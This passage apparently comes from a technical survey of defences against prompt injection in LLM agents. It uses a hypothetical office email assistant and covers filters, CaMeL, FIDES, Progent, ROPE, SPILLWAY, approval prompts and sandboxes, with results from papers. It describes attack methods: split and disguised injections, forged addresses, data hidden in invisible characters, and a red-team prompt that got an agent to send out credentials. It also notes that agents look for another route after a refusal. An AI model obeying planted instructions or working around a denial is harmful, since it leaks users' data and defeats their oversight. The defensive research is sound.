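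On GPT-4o, MELON reduced the success rate of the strongest of four fixed attacks from 51.0% to 0.95%. It also did well on Llama 3.3 (2024) and o3-mini (2025). However, it roughly doubles the number of model calls, and it reduced the share of ordinary tasks GPT-4o completed from 80.4% to 68.0%. MELON raised false alarms in nine of the 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out whatever some outside text said. Zhu and colleagues reasonably argue that these are real risks, but the assistant could keep stopping when an employee asks it to deal with anything the suppliers need.

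MELON compares only tool calls, and 48 of the 66 attacks that got past it acted through the agent's answer, for example by making the agent recommend an expensive purchase. MELON would presumably also miss forged data, because the rerun contains no request to send the contract anywhere.

The paper calls the defence provable, but the guarantee covers a version that reruns the agent with $n$ different neutral requests and averages the similarity scores. If the expected score under attack is $\mu$ and the threshold $\theta$ is lower, the chance of missing the attack is at most $e^{-2n(\mu-\theta)^2}$. With 100 reruns, $\mu=0.7$ and $\theta=0.5$, the bound is about 0.03%. The formula assumes that the reruns err independently, which they may not, because they all contain the same hostile text. The bound also doesn't apply if the attacker finds wording that pushes $\mu$ below $\theta$. The adaptive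 attacks of Nasr and colleagues got past the ordinary version most of the time.

### Whether the tests are too easy

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried an even simpler firewall. They gave a language model the user's request and had it rewrite each tool result to remove anything that looked like an injection. On GPT-4o, attack success in AgentDojo fell from 57.7% to zero. The agent completed 74.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with a published figure of 53.6% for CaMeL, a much more elaborate defence. In three other public test sets, attack success with the firewall was between zero and 16.3%.

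They took this mainly as a sign that the tests were too easy, but they also found faults in the scoring. In some AgentDojo cases, the planted text replaces information that the task needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent fails the task even if it resists the attack. Another test set, Agent Security Bench, added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate dropped from 73.6% to 9.3%.

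The researchers then wrote stronger attacks for AgentDojo's simulated workplace chat. They tried ordinary injections first, then injections disguised as trustworthy background information. Finally, they had a model use information about the defence to rewrite the failed injections for up to ten rounds. The firewall's failure rate rose from zero to 30.0%. PromptArmor's was 75.5%, mostly because of the disguised injections, although its developers had reported 0.34% against a different automated attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had an interest in showing that their firewall beat PromptArmor, so the gap between the two is weak evidence. The 30.0% is more convincing because it counts against their own work.

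### Attacks that look harmless

David C warns developers about filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A trained detector can recognise some new wordings, but disguised instructions are harder to detect than reworded ones. OpenAI says this is why filters seldom catch messages like the restructuring email, though it gives no catch rates. To judge that email, a filter would need information on whether the company really had a compliance system that required the employee's address.

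An attacker may not need to put the whole instruction in one place. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) tested attacks that split an instruction into incomplete pieces within a long text and relied on the agent to put them together. After an automated search refined the wording, these attacks succeeded in 61.4% of cases on average across seven models, compared with 32.8% for a similar search using complete instructions. Success rates ranged from 8.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 91.4% for Gemma 4 31B. With the pieces in separate tool results, the average still reached 47.6%.

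Lee and colleagues tested agents without filters, so these points about filters are inferences. A detector that checks documents one at a time would never receive the complete instruction. But the attack needs a cue telling the agent to combine the pieces, and a sanitiser such as CommandSans might delete that cue. The search could also take up to 129 trial runs on the target agent, which many attackers couldn't carry out unnoticed.

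Filters still help against crude attacks, which are common. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web came from a few dozen templates, and a simple filter could remove many of them before the model read them. Good filters can also stop stronger attacks. Anthropic's probes stopped most attempts by the company's strongest trained attacker. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to look for vendors who understand how their product reduces the risk.

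### One real alarm in 500

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company scans a million documents a day and ten of them are hostile. Its detector catches 95% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. On an average day it catches 9.5 attacks and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.95\times 10}{0.95\times 10+0.005\times 999{,}990}\approx 0.0019$$

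or roughly one in 500. If someone spent a minute on each alarm, the company would need more than 80 hours of work a day to find nine or ten attacks.

Many detectors also have an error rate higher than 0.5%. The layered defence in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless documents, which would mean 57,000 false alarms a day. PromptArmor's lowest rate in AgentDojo was 0.07%, with GPT-4o. That would mean 700 false alarms a day, and about one alarm in 70 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, a detector could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless documents. To show that a detector was that accurate, a team would have to run it on more than 300,000 harmless documents without a false alarm.

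Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that under strict limits on false alarms, the share of attacks caught could fall almost to zero when the harmless texts contained attack-like words.

An alarm still raises the chance that a document is hostile about 190-fold, from one in 100,000 to roughly one in 500. That justifies an automatic response that barely interrupts the employee, but not blocking her work or calling in a person each time.

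### Where to put the filter

A filter should check all outside text that reaches the model. For the office assistant, that means emails, files, tool results, tool descriptions, and notes the assistant is about to save. A filter that checks only what the employee types would miss the supplier's email. The filter should also check attachments and web pages after the software has converted them into the text the model will receive, because conversion can expose text that was hidden in the original.

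The software should scan each email separately, so that flagging one doesn't disrupt the summary of the other eleven. A second scan of the combined context might catch instructions split across several messages, though nobody seems to have tested this against the attacks in *Divide and Inject*.

When the filter flags an email, the software should delete the suspicious passage, pass on the rest, and tell the employee that it removed something. The notice should use fixed wording, because quoting the deleted passage would put it back in the assistant's context. The employee can open the original in her mail program if she needs it. Deletion is riskier in a contract or an invoice, where a few missing words can change the meaning. For these documents, the assistant could instead read the full text with file search and outgoing mail switched off, so the employee still gets her summary.

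An email that passes the filter should get no extra privileges, since a carefully written attack is the kind most likely to pass.

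## Designing the application so that a hijacked model can do little

If the supplier's email gets past the filter and fools the model, ordinary software can still stop the price list from being sent by applying a rule that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. For example, it can block mail to any address taken from an email. Several research groups have built agents around such rules, and some of these agents let almost no attacks through even when the model is easy to fool. However, the rules also cause the agents to finish fewer of the tasks people give them.

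### Two models, one of which never reads the mail

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes a design that many later ones build on. It uses two language models and ordinary software called the controller. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives outside text. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text instead.

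Suppose the employee asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model issues a command to fetch the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then issues a command to summarize VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and displays it to the employee. The privileged model handles only the names. If the email contains an order to find the price list, only the quarantined model reads that order, and it cannot search for anything.

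Willison's one exception is that the quarantined model may pass back an answer from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "complaint", because the controller can check that the answer is on the list.

He also called his own proposal "pretty bad". It is harder to build and worse to use than an ordinary assistant, and one programming mistake that leaks outside text to the privileged model would undo the protection. The employee could still believe a hostile summary and paste private data into a website.

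Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another gap. An attacker can change a value that the plan uses without changing the plan itself. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the delivery schedule to the address in the supplier's latest email. The quarantined model has to find that address, and an instruction in the email can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model passes the address on without seeing it, and the schedule goes to the attacker.

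### CaMeL

Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025 to close that gap. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. For the delivery schedule, the program might look like this:

```
email    = get_latest_email(sender="supplier")
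address  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the delivery address", email)
schedule = get_file("delivery schedule")
send_email(to=address, attachment=schedule)
```

The privileged model writes all four lines before any software opens the email. An interpreter then runs them and records where each value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities. The quarantined model derived the address from an email sent from outside the company, so the interpreter treats the address as coming from outside too.

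Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. In this example, the policy always allows reading mail, but allows sending only to a trusted recipient, such as an address the user has already approved. The attacker's address isn't trusted, so the interpreter stops at the fourth line and either refuses the call or prompts the employee for approval.

The attack on the price list stops earlier. If the employee asks only for a summary of her overnight mail, the program fetches the mail, has the quarantined model summarise it, and displays the result. The program contains no line that searches files or sends mail, and the privileged model, which could have added one, never reads the supplier's paragraph. But her original request also told the assistant to deal with anything the suppliers needed, and the privileged model can't write a program for needs it hasn't read about.

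The split also improves privacy. The company that runs the privileged model receives the employee's request but none of her mail, and the quarantined model can be small enough to run on her own machine.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents. It proves that, in the extended system, outside text can't make the agent depart from its program (control-flow integrity) and the agent's actions comply with the security policy. Outside text can still influence which branch of the program runs, which the paper calls branch steering. For example, if the program accepts a meeting when an email proposes a date before Friday and declines it otherwise, the sender decides which of the two happens. The paper also accepts a criticism from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that the interpreter can go on treating a value as trusted when an outsider's text determined it indirectly,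 through a branch that the program didn't take.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) lists further gaps. CaMeL assumes that the user's own request is harmless, and it doesn't inspect the final text it shows the user. Data can also leak through side channels. For example, a program that makes one harmless web request for each item on a confidential list reveals the length of the list to anyone who can count the requests.

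### How much CaMeL stops and how much it costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Tallam and Miller put that share at 67% but don't give the rate for an undefended agent, which is needed to judge how much CaMeL reduces task completion. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) have since tested CaMeL on 15 open models, most of them small, in *CapLite*. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares an adapted version of CaMeL with its own defence, and Ma and colleagues included CaMeL in the AutoDojo tests.

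| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Same model, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 26.3% | 66.7% |
| Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini | 1.8% | 52.6% | 77.2% |
| Ma and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 28.1% | 63.2% |
| Xu and colleagues, average of 15 models | 0.14% | 24.9% | 59.4% |
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29.9% | Not reported |

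These runs confirm the security result. In tests by Xu and colleagues, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them against a single model with 2.6 billion parameters. But the runs don't support the idea that CaMeL has only minor drawbacks.

Some tasks fail under CaMeL because the model never writes a working program. This happened in more than 15% of runs on eight of the 15 models, and in 68% of runs on one. CaMeL has the model repair a faulty program up to ten times, so it used about 94,000 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent. Better models may reduce these problems. GPT-5.4-mini completed twice as many tasks under CaMeL as GPT-4o-mini did, although Xu and colleagues found no clear trend across their 15 models.

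The policies also prevent some tasks from being completed, and better models won't fix that. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 AgentDojo tasks with its policy checks on. On the workplace chat tasks, it completed 7 of 21. A separate system with similar policies completed 15 of the same 21 tasks with its checks off and 8 with them on. Its developers observed that many of the tasks need data to flow in ways that no secure policy would allow.

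### Six patterns for narrower agents

CaMeL is meant for general-purpose agents. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that such agents can offer reliable security guarantees with current language models. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, they recommend building agents that can do less. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to apply this principle.

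| Pattern | How it works | A fitting use | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | A shop's chatbot that links customers to their last order | Any request the developer didn't foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Sending today's calendar to a named manager | Changing the plan; outside text can still alter the message |
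| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which another step combines | Finding this month's invoices in a large folder | Free-form answers; a hostile file can still pass itself off as an invoice |
| Two models | The privileged model handles outside text only by name | Taking an address from an email without showing the email to the planner | Reacting to what the text contains; the extracted value may be false |
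| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Jobs with several steps that the request makes clear | Steps that nobody could foresee; outside text can still alter the message |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's words before the model writes its reply | A car dealer's chatbot that quotes prices from a database | Details of the request that might have improved the reply |

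The first and last patterns help against a hostile user. The car buyer may have argued for a huge discount, but when the model writes the quote, its context contains only the database's answer.

An office assistant can use several patterns at once. For the overnight mail, map-reduce would use a separate model call to read each email and return only a category, such as "needs a reply". The supplier's paragraph could then cause its own email to be miscategorized, but it couldn't affect the other eleven. To reply to a named client, the assistant could plan its actions first.

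Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the example of an email assistant to show what an attacker could still do. If the user replies to an attacker's email, a hidden instruction could make the quarantined model include confidential information in the draft, encoded in invisible characters. The plan would still be exactly what the user asked for, and she could miss the theft even if she read the draft carefully.

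### Labels that follow the data

Information flow control, an older security technique, can prevent some thefts of that kind. It labels each piece of data and computes a new label for anything derived from it. CaMeL's capabilities work similarly. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses labels but lets the model choose one call at a time, as an ordinary agent does.

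A label can list who may have written the data, $W$, and who may read it, $S$. If the assistant combines two texts, the result gets

$$W = W_1 \cup W_2, \qquad S = S_1 \cap S_2$$

When an output draws on two texts, anyone who could have written either text could have influenced the output, and only people who may read both texts may read it. For example, if a draft draws on a supplier's email and a price list that only staff may read, the supplier could have influenced the draft but may not read it.

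Before a tool call, the software can check two policies. Under the first, a consequential action goes ahead only if the choice of action and its inputs are trusted. Under the second, data may go out only if every recipient is a permitted reader. If $R$ is the set of recipients, this means

$$R \subseteq S$$

An attacker can still hijack the model under the second policy, but can do less damage. However the model was fooled, it can't send the price list to the address the supplier chose. Hiding the prices in the draft as unprintable characters doesn't help, because the label depends on what the model read.

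Applied simply, the first policy would make the assistant's whole context untrusted after one outside email, and the assistant could send nothing afterwards. FIDES avoids this by storing a tool result under a name, as in the two-model design, but only when the result would make the context less trusted or more secret. The model can read all other results directly. A team can also relax the policy to require a trusted recipient but let the message body draw on outside text.

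When the model needs to know something about text that is hidden from it, it can ask an isolated model a question and fix the form of the answer. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, so a team may choose to let it influence a consequential action. That is reasonable for "does this email ask for a delivery date?" but not for "should we pay this invoice?", because an attacker who can turn that answer into a yes can get the invoice paid.

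With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Without them, attacks got through, so hiding the data wasn't enough alone. With the policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. The guarantee covers only direct flows of data, so someone who can watch the sequence of tool calls may still infer a little about what the agent read. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter guarantee would rule out almost any visible action after the agent had read something secret.

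### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies least privilege to each request by limiting the agent to a list of permitted calls instead of using labels. A language model writes this list, called a privilege policy, from the user's request. If the employee asks the assistant to send the delivery schedule to a client, the policy might allow a search for that file and mail to that client's address. Ordinary software compares each call with the policy and blocks any call that no rule allows.

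Some requests need more permissions as the work goes on, so the language model can propose changes after each tool result. An attacker may have written that result. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare the old policy $P$ with the proposed policy $P'$. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

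$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Anything else counts as an expansion and needs approval. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink unless somebody agrees to enlarge them.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept the agent about as useful as before. In that test, Shi and colleagues approved every policy expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

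Other teams' results are less encouraging. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, each model wrote its own policies. A total of 676 attacks succeeded, across 14 of the 15 models, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 43.8%. Larger models didn't write safer policies. Within the Qwen3 family, attack success rose from 3.0% on the smallest model to 14.2% on the largest, because the larger models followed injections more readily and their policies didn't block enough of them to compensate. Progent's software enforces a policy exactly, but this doesn't help if the policy allows the attack. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the same point about handwritten policies, and warns that a hostile tool result may lead to a looser policy. The solver detects such a change, but someone still has to reject it.

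Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, uses fixed rules to derive the policy from the tools' descriptions instead of having the model write it. Every recipient, amount or web address in a consequential call must appear word for word in the user's request, or she must confirm it. None of 13,935 attack attempts succeeded. But CapLite completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, and the assistant would have to stop and ask whenever the employee named a client without typing the address.

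### Checking where the address came from

A person who asks an assistant to write to a client expects it to look up the address. Two defences from the second half of 2026 try to allow the lookup without letting an attacker supply the address.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) relies on evidence that mail systems and other platforms already hold. The value of a sensitive input may come from the user's request, from a source that the user named and the platform has authenticated, or from the user's own protected records, such as a log of past payments. Before the task starts, a language model called the router reads only the request and other trusted information, and decides which of these origins to accept for each sensitive input. The agent then works as usual, but each time it tries to change or send something, ordinary software checks that the value of each sensitive input appears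 whole in a text from an accepted origin. If partial matches counted, a trusted text containing notevil.com would also allow evil.com.

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the schedule to Lily, whose address is in the employee's inbox. ROPE accepts the address on an authenticated email from Lily. It rejects an address that appears only in the body of a stranger's message, even if the stranger claims to be Lily, and rewording the message doesn't change the decision.

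Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on *AgentDyn* (2026), a set of 60 tasks in which the agent often has to change its plan because of what it reads. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, ROPE reduced attack success from 49.6% to 0.3%. The agent completed 36.7% of ordinary tasks with ROPE, compared with 46.7% undefended, 6.7% with Progent and none with CaMeL. However, ROPE's router was Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model than the agent it protected. With cheaper routers, the agent completed between 20.0% and 23.3% of tasks, and up to 5.8% of attacks succeeded. Forbidding the router to loosen any default rule cut attack success to zero for every router tested, but the agent then completed at most 18.3% of tasks with the cheaper routers.

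*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) checks the targets of the model's tool calls without using a router. It collects addresses and account numbers from labelled fields, such as an email's sender field, before the software turns the record into text for the model. It allows a target that the user named, or one that came from a labelled field and doesn't also appear in free text, such as an email's body. This should block the forged senders used in agent data injection, because a fake record inside an email's body is still free text. Fixed rules also delete text that looks like an instruction. A small judge model can reopen some refused calls, but never one whose target was in the deleted text.

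In AgentDojo tests with three models, none of 2,847 standard attacks succeeded against SPILLWAY. It completed 52.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with 54.0% for the undefended agent. Under attack, it completed 47.4% of tasks, compared with 41.7% for the undefended agent. On AgentDyn, SPILLWAY completed 44.8% of tasks under attack, while ROPE with its stronger router completed 38.5%. SPILLWAY adds less than one model call per task.

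Some of this success depends on the test, because one of the deletion rules matches the exact template that AgentDojo's standard attack uses. Still, with one of the models, the check on targets alone stopped every standard attack. Lim and colleagues also replayed attacks from a trained attacker, without adapting them to SPILLWAY, and these succeeded 0.6% of the time.

SPILLWAY protects the office assistant less well when the attacker is the email's sender. If the supplier's paragraph contains an instruction to send the price list to some other outside address, SPILLWAY refuses. But if the instruction is to reply with the price list, the basic check allows it, because the supplier's real address is in the sender field. Lim and colleagues tried 126 cases in which the attacker was the sender. Only one attack worked on the undefended agent, and SPILLWAY blocked it, but one case is too few to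 show that it would block others. A reader label on the price list would stop the price-list attack whoever the sender was.

### The limits in Chrome's agent

Google has applied some of these ideas in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes limits on which websites the browser's agent can reach. For each task, a gating function that never receives web content sorts sites into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. If the agent is collecting a recipe from one site and filling a basket at another, a hijacked model can't also open the user's bank site. A fixed check also blocks any web address the model writes unless it is a known public one, because an invented address could carry private data out.

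A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each proposed action and can veto it. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. Google based this arrangement partly on the two-model design and CaMeL. The agent also stops to get the user's approval before steps such as payments.

Chrome offers weaker protection than CaMeL in one respect, because the model that plans the next step also reads the web pages. The critic is also a model, so its decisions aren't guaranteed to be right. The limits on which sites the agent can use don't help when the attack and the target are on the same site, such as when a review in an online shop leads the agent to buy something there.

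The first version also omitted the design's separate list of sites the agent could read, and tracked only the sites where it could act. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026), written for business customers, repeats that Chrome confines the agent to sites relevant to the task, but doesn't mention the list of readable sites. Neither post gives a success rate for attacks, so a buyer can't judge from them how well the design works.

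### False content that stays within the rules

Most of these defences control where an action goes more closely than what it contains, as ROPE's failures illustrate. Across all its tests, 51 standard attacks succeeded. In 23, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. In 21, nearly all involving a workplace chat, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient. In one of these, the user asked the agent to send a colleague a summary of an article, and the agent also sent her a phishing link from the article. ROPE allowed this because the user had named the colleague and a message can contain any text. In the other seven, the user had let content that an attacker could write entirely determine a sensitive value.

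None of these cases breaks ROPE's guarantee, which covers only the inputs it guards. CaMeL's guarantee also holds if a supplier's false bank details end up in the morning summary, because every tool call was in the program.

False content can do more harm when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because what the agent sees can determine where it clicks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents and adds models that check the screen. A fake cookie notice and an attack on the pixels of the screen image both got past those checks.

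Tallam and Miller propose scanning each answer for suspicious links and instructions before the user sees it. This might catch the phishing link, but the filter couldn't verify the supplier's account number. Ma and colleagues suggest that platforms could certify content as well as senders. A company can already do something similar for bank details by having the assistant take account numbers only from the company's own supplier records.

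### When the next step depends on the email

Planning in advance limits an email assistant more than Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest. They argue that the assistant loses little, because outside text should very rarely decide which actions it takes. That is true of a request like "tell my regular collaborators that I'm away next week". But an employee may also want the assistant to deal with whatever the suppliers need, which depends on what the suppliers write, and such requests are a large part of the reason to have an assistant.

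In one AgentDyn task, the user says that John has emailed about a code repository and asks the agent to follow John's instructions. A defence called DRIFT, which restricts the agent to a plan based on the user's request, blocked the first step because it departed from the plan. Another defence, ROPE, allowed the work because the user had named John and the mail system had authenticated him. This is safe only if John is trustworthy and nobody else has broken into his account.

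In another task, the agent has to collect an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The account number appears only on the bill, so ROPE blocks the payment even when there is no attack. Of the 96 ordinary tasks that failed after ROPE blocked a call, 83 failed for this reason. Ma and colleagues argue that a real number and a forged one would come from the same place, so checking the origin can't tell them apart. They would rather have the task fail than guess. The user can avoid the problem by supplying the account number, but then she has to do part of the job herself.

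*The LLMbda Calculus* proposes a more flexible remedy called endorsement, in which the program explicitly accepts a particular piece of outside data for a particular purpose. Its system, Randori, completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policy checks on, and lost some of that advantage when the researchers removed endorsement. Endorsement measurably reduced security on the tasks that needed it. For the office assistant, the company might endorse delivery dates from suppliers' emails but never account numbers.

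Other kinds of defence also struggle with tasks like these. *AgentDyn* found that attacks on its tasks very rarely succeeded against most defences running on GPT-4o, mainly because those defences blocked so much. Even Meta-SecAlign, which relies on training and had completed about 80% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, completed only 53.4% of AgentDyn's.

### The work of writing the rules

Somebody has to write policies that set what each tool may do with data from each source. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users must write and maintain these policies, and that people asked to approve too many exceptions stop reading the requests. Willison, who calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't rely on more AI, says asking users to think about security policies makes him deeply nervous. He hopes for good defaults and a clear interface. Tallam and Miller expect duplicated and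 inconsistent rules in a company with hundreds of tools, and recommend a central set of shared rules, such as "share only within the company".

ROPE needs one table for each set of tools, listing the inputs an attacker could use to do harm and a default rule for each. Its designers describe this work as small and fixed. They had Claude Opus 4.8 draft the tables and then reviewed them. But *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left ROPE out of a comparison on one benchmark because each of the benchmark's 349 environments would have needed its own audited table. SPILLWAY needs less preparation, but a team still has to declare which fields in a new tool hold recipients and which hold free text.

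If such a table omits an input by mistake, ROPE doesn't check that input, and the guarantee no longer covers it. CapLite instead blocks any tool whose name and description it can't classify, so a mistake there keeps the user from completing a task.

The table for the office assistant would be short, since the assistant has only a few tools and the company chose all of them. The table becomes much harder to keep complete if employees can connect their own tools, because the company would have to add each one before anyone used it.

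## Confirmation, containment and monitoring

The rules in the previous section leave some tool calls for a person to decide, and they can't stop attacks that nobody anticipated. Once the office assistant is in daily use, the company also depends on the employee's approval, on limits around the software, and on noticing an attack soon enough to interrupt it. Approval is the most common of these safeguards but has the weakest evidence that it works.

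### Which actions need consent

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software blocks every action on a forbidden list, allows every action on a low-risk list, and asks a person about the rest. The lists depend on whether an action can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. The six-agency guidance quoted by Cybersecurity Dive calls for human approval wherever errors would do serious harm, "such as system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records" (egress is traffic leaving the network). *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, adds payments, external emails and changes of privilege to these examples.

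For the office assistant, the lists might look like this:

| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Read mail, search files, draft a reply | Go ahead |
| Move a message to another folder | Go ahead, and keep a way to undo it |
| Send anything outside the company | Ask |
| Delete mail permanently, create a forwarding rule, change who can open a file | Never |

A forwarding rule would keep copying the employee's mail to an attacker long after the session ended, and she can easily set one up herself on the rare occasions she needs one.

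When someone refuses an agent's request, the refusal has to block other ways of achieving the same effect as well as the specific tool call. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a request is denied. If the employee refuses to let the assistant attach the price list, the assistant may paste the prices into the message instead.

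### Approval by habit

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That alone doesn't prove they are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. They also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do push back when a request seems worth reading.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check, which blocked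 89% of the same commands. Even so, the decline over a session would be expected if people approve prompts out of habit, and the office assistant's user will see far more than 50 prompts.

Some people stop reading confirmation prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

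In one test, users who wrote their own rules in advance blocked less of an agent's overreach than users who had to approve every action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of these. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions that came back to them. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the second covers only the actions that the rules sent back.

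The company should therefore decide for itself which actions the assistant may never take, and show the employee few confirmation prompts. It could also ask her to approve a whole plan, which people seem to examine more closely than single actions. However, a plan she approves before the assistant opens her mail can't cover requests the assistant later finds there.

### What the request must show

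*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the usual confirmation prompt does not show the violation. A user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look normal. The user can recognise the violation only if she knows what went into the file and remembers her original restriction.

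The researchers compared four kinds of request, with 20 volunteers judging each kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs to the tool as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
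| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The final improvement, from the log to a plain statement of the consequence, could be chance because the study was small. For the price list, such a statement might read: "The attachment is the current price list from the staff-only folder. This will send it to an address that first appeared in an email this morning." The confirmation request should also quote what the employee originally asked for.

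When an application asks a user to confirm an action, it should take the details it shows from its own record of tool calls. A hijacked model might describe the action misleadingly, and even a careful user can't give meaningful consent based on false information.

Reading forty requests a day properly, at 33 seconds each, would take the employee 22 minutes. The volunteers also knew they were there to judge requests, and half of those requests were unsafe. An employee who meets one attack in a year of honest requests will probably do worse than 24%. When Hossain and colleagues instead let their monitoring software block actions by itself, one test agent's unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Where software can recognise a violation, it should block the action without asking the employee.

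### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, isolates a program more strongly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes both. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but write only inside the project folder, and it denies network access by default. Because the agent could then do most of its work without risk to anything outside the sandbox, permission prompts fell by 84%.

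Containment can work even when the model has no reason to be suspicious. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server, which it did in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the employee had entered the prompt, checking the action against the user's wishes would not have caught the theft. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach or blocked the unknown server would have stopped it.

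A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it. An agent with access to a folder of contracts can still damage them, although Claude Cowork lets users share a folder in a mode that prevents deletion. Data can also leave through any approved domain, as it did when researchers uploaded a Cowork user's files to their own Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed this with a small program inside the virtual machine that rejects requests to its service that don't carry that session's own token. It now advises treating each approved domain as permission to use every function available there.

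Confirmation also needs to come before any project code runs. Three flaws reported in Claude Code let a project's files run code before the user had answered whether to trust the folder. Isolation can make monitoring harder for defenders. Companies found that their security software couldn't inspect the inside of Cowork's virtual machine, and they could only export its event logs afterwards.

The office assistant might need a sandbox only for opening attachments. The program that converts them to text should run there without network access. The mail server can apply a similar limit to outgoing mail by delivering the assistant's messages only to domains on a list. This would stop mail to a stranger's address but not a reply to the supplier, because the company would have to approve the supplier's domain.

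### Spending caps and a way back

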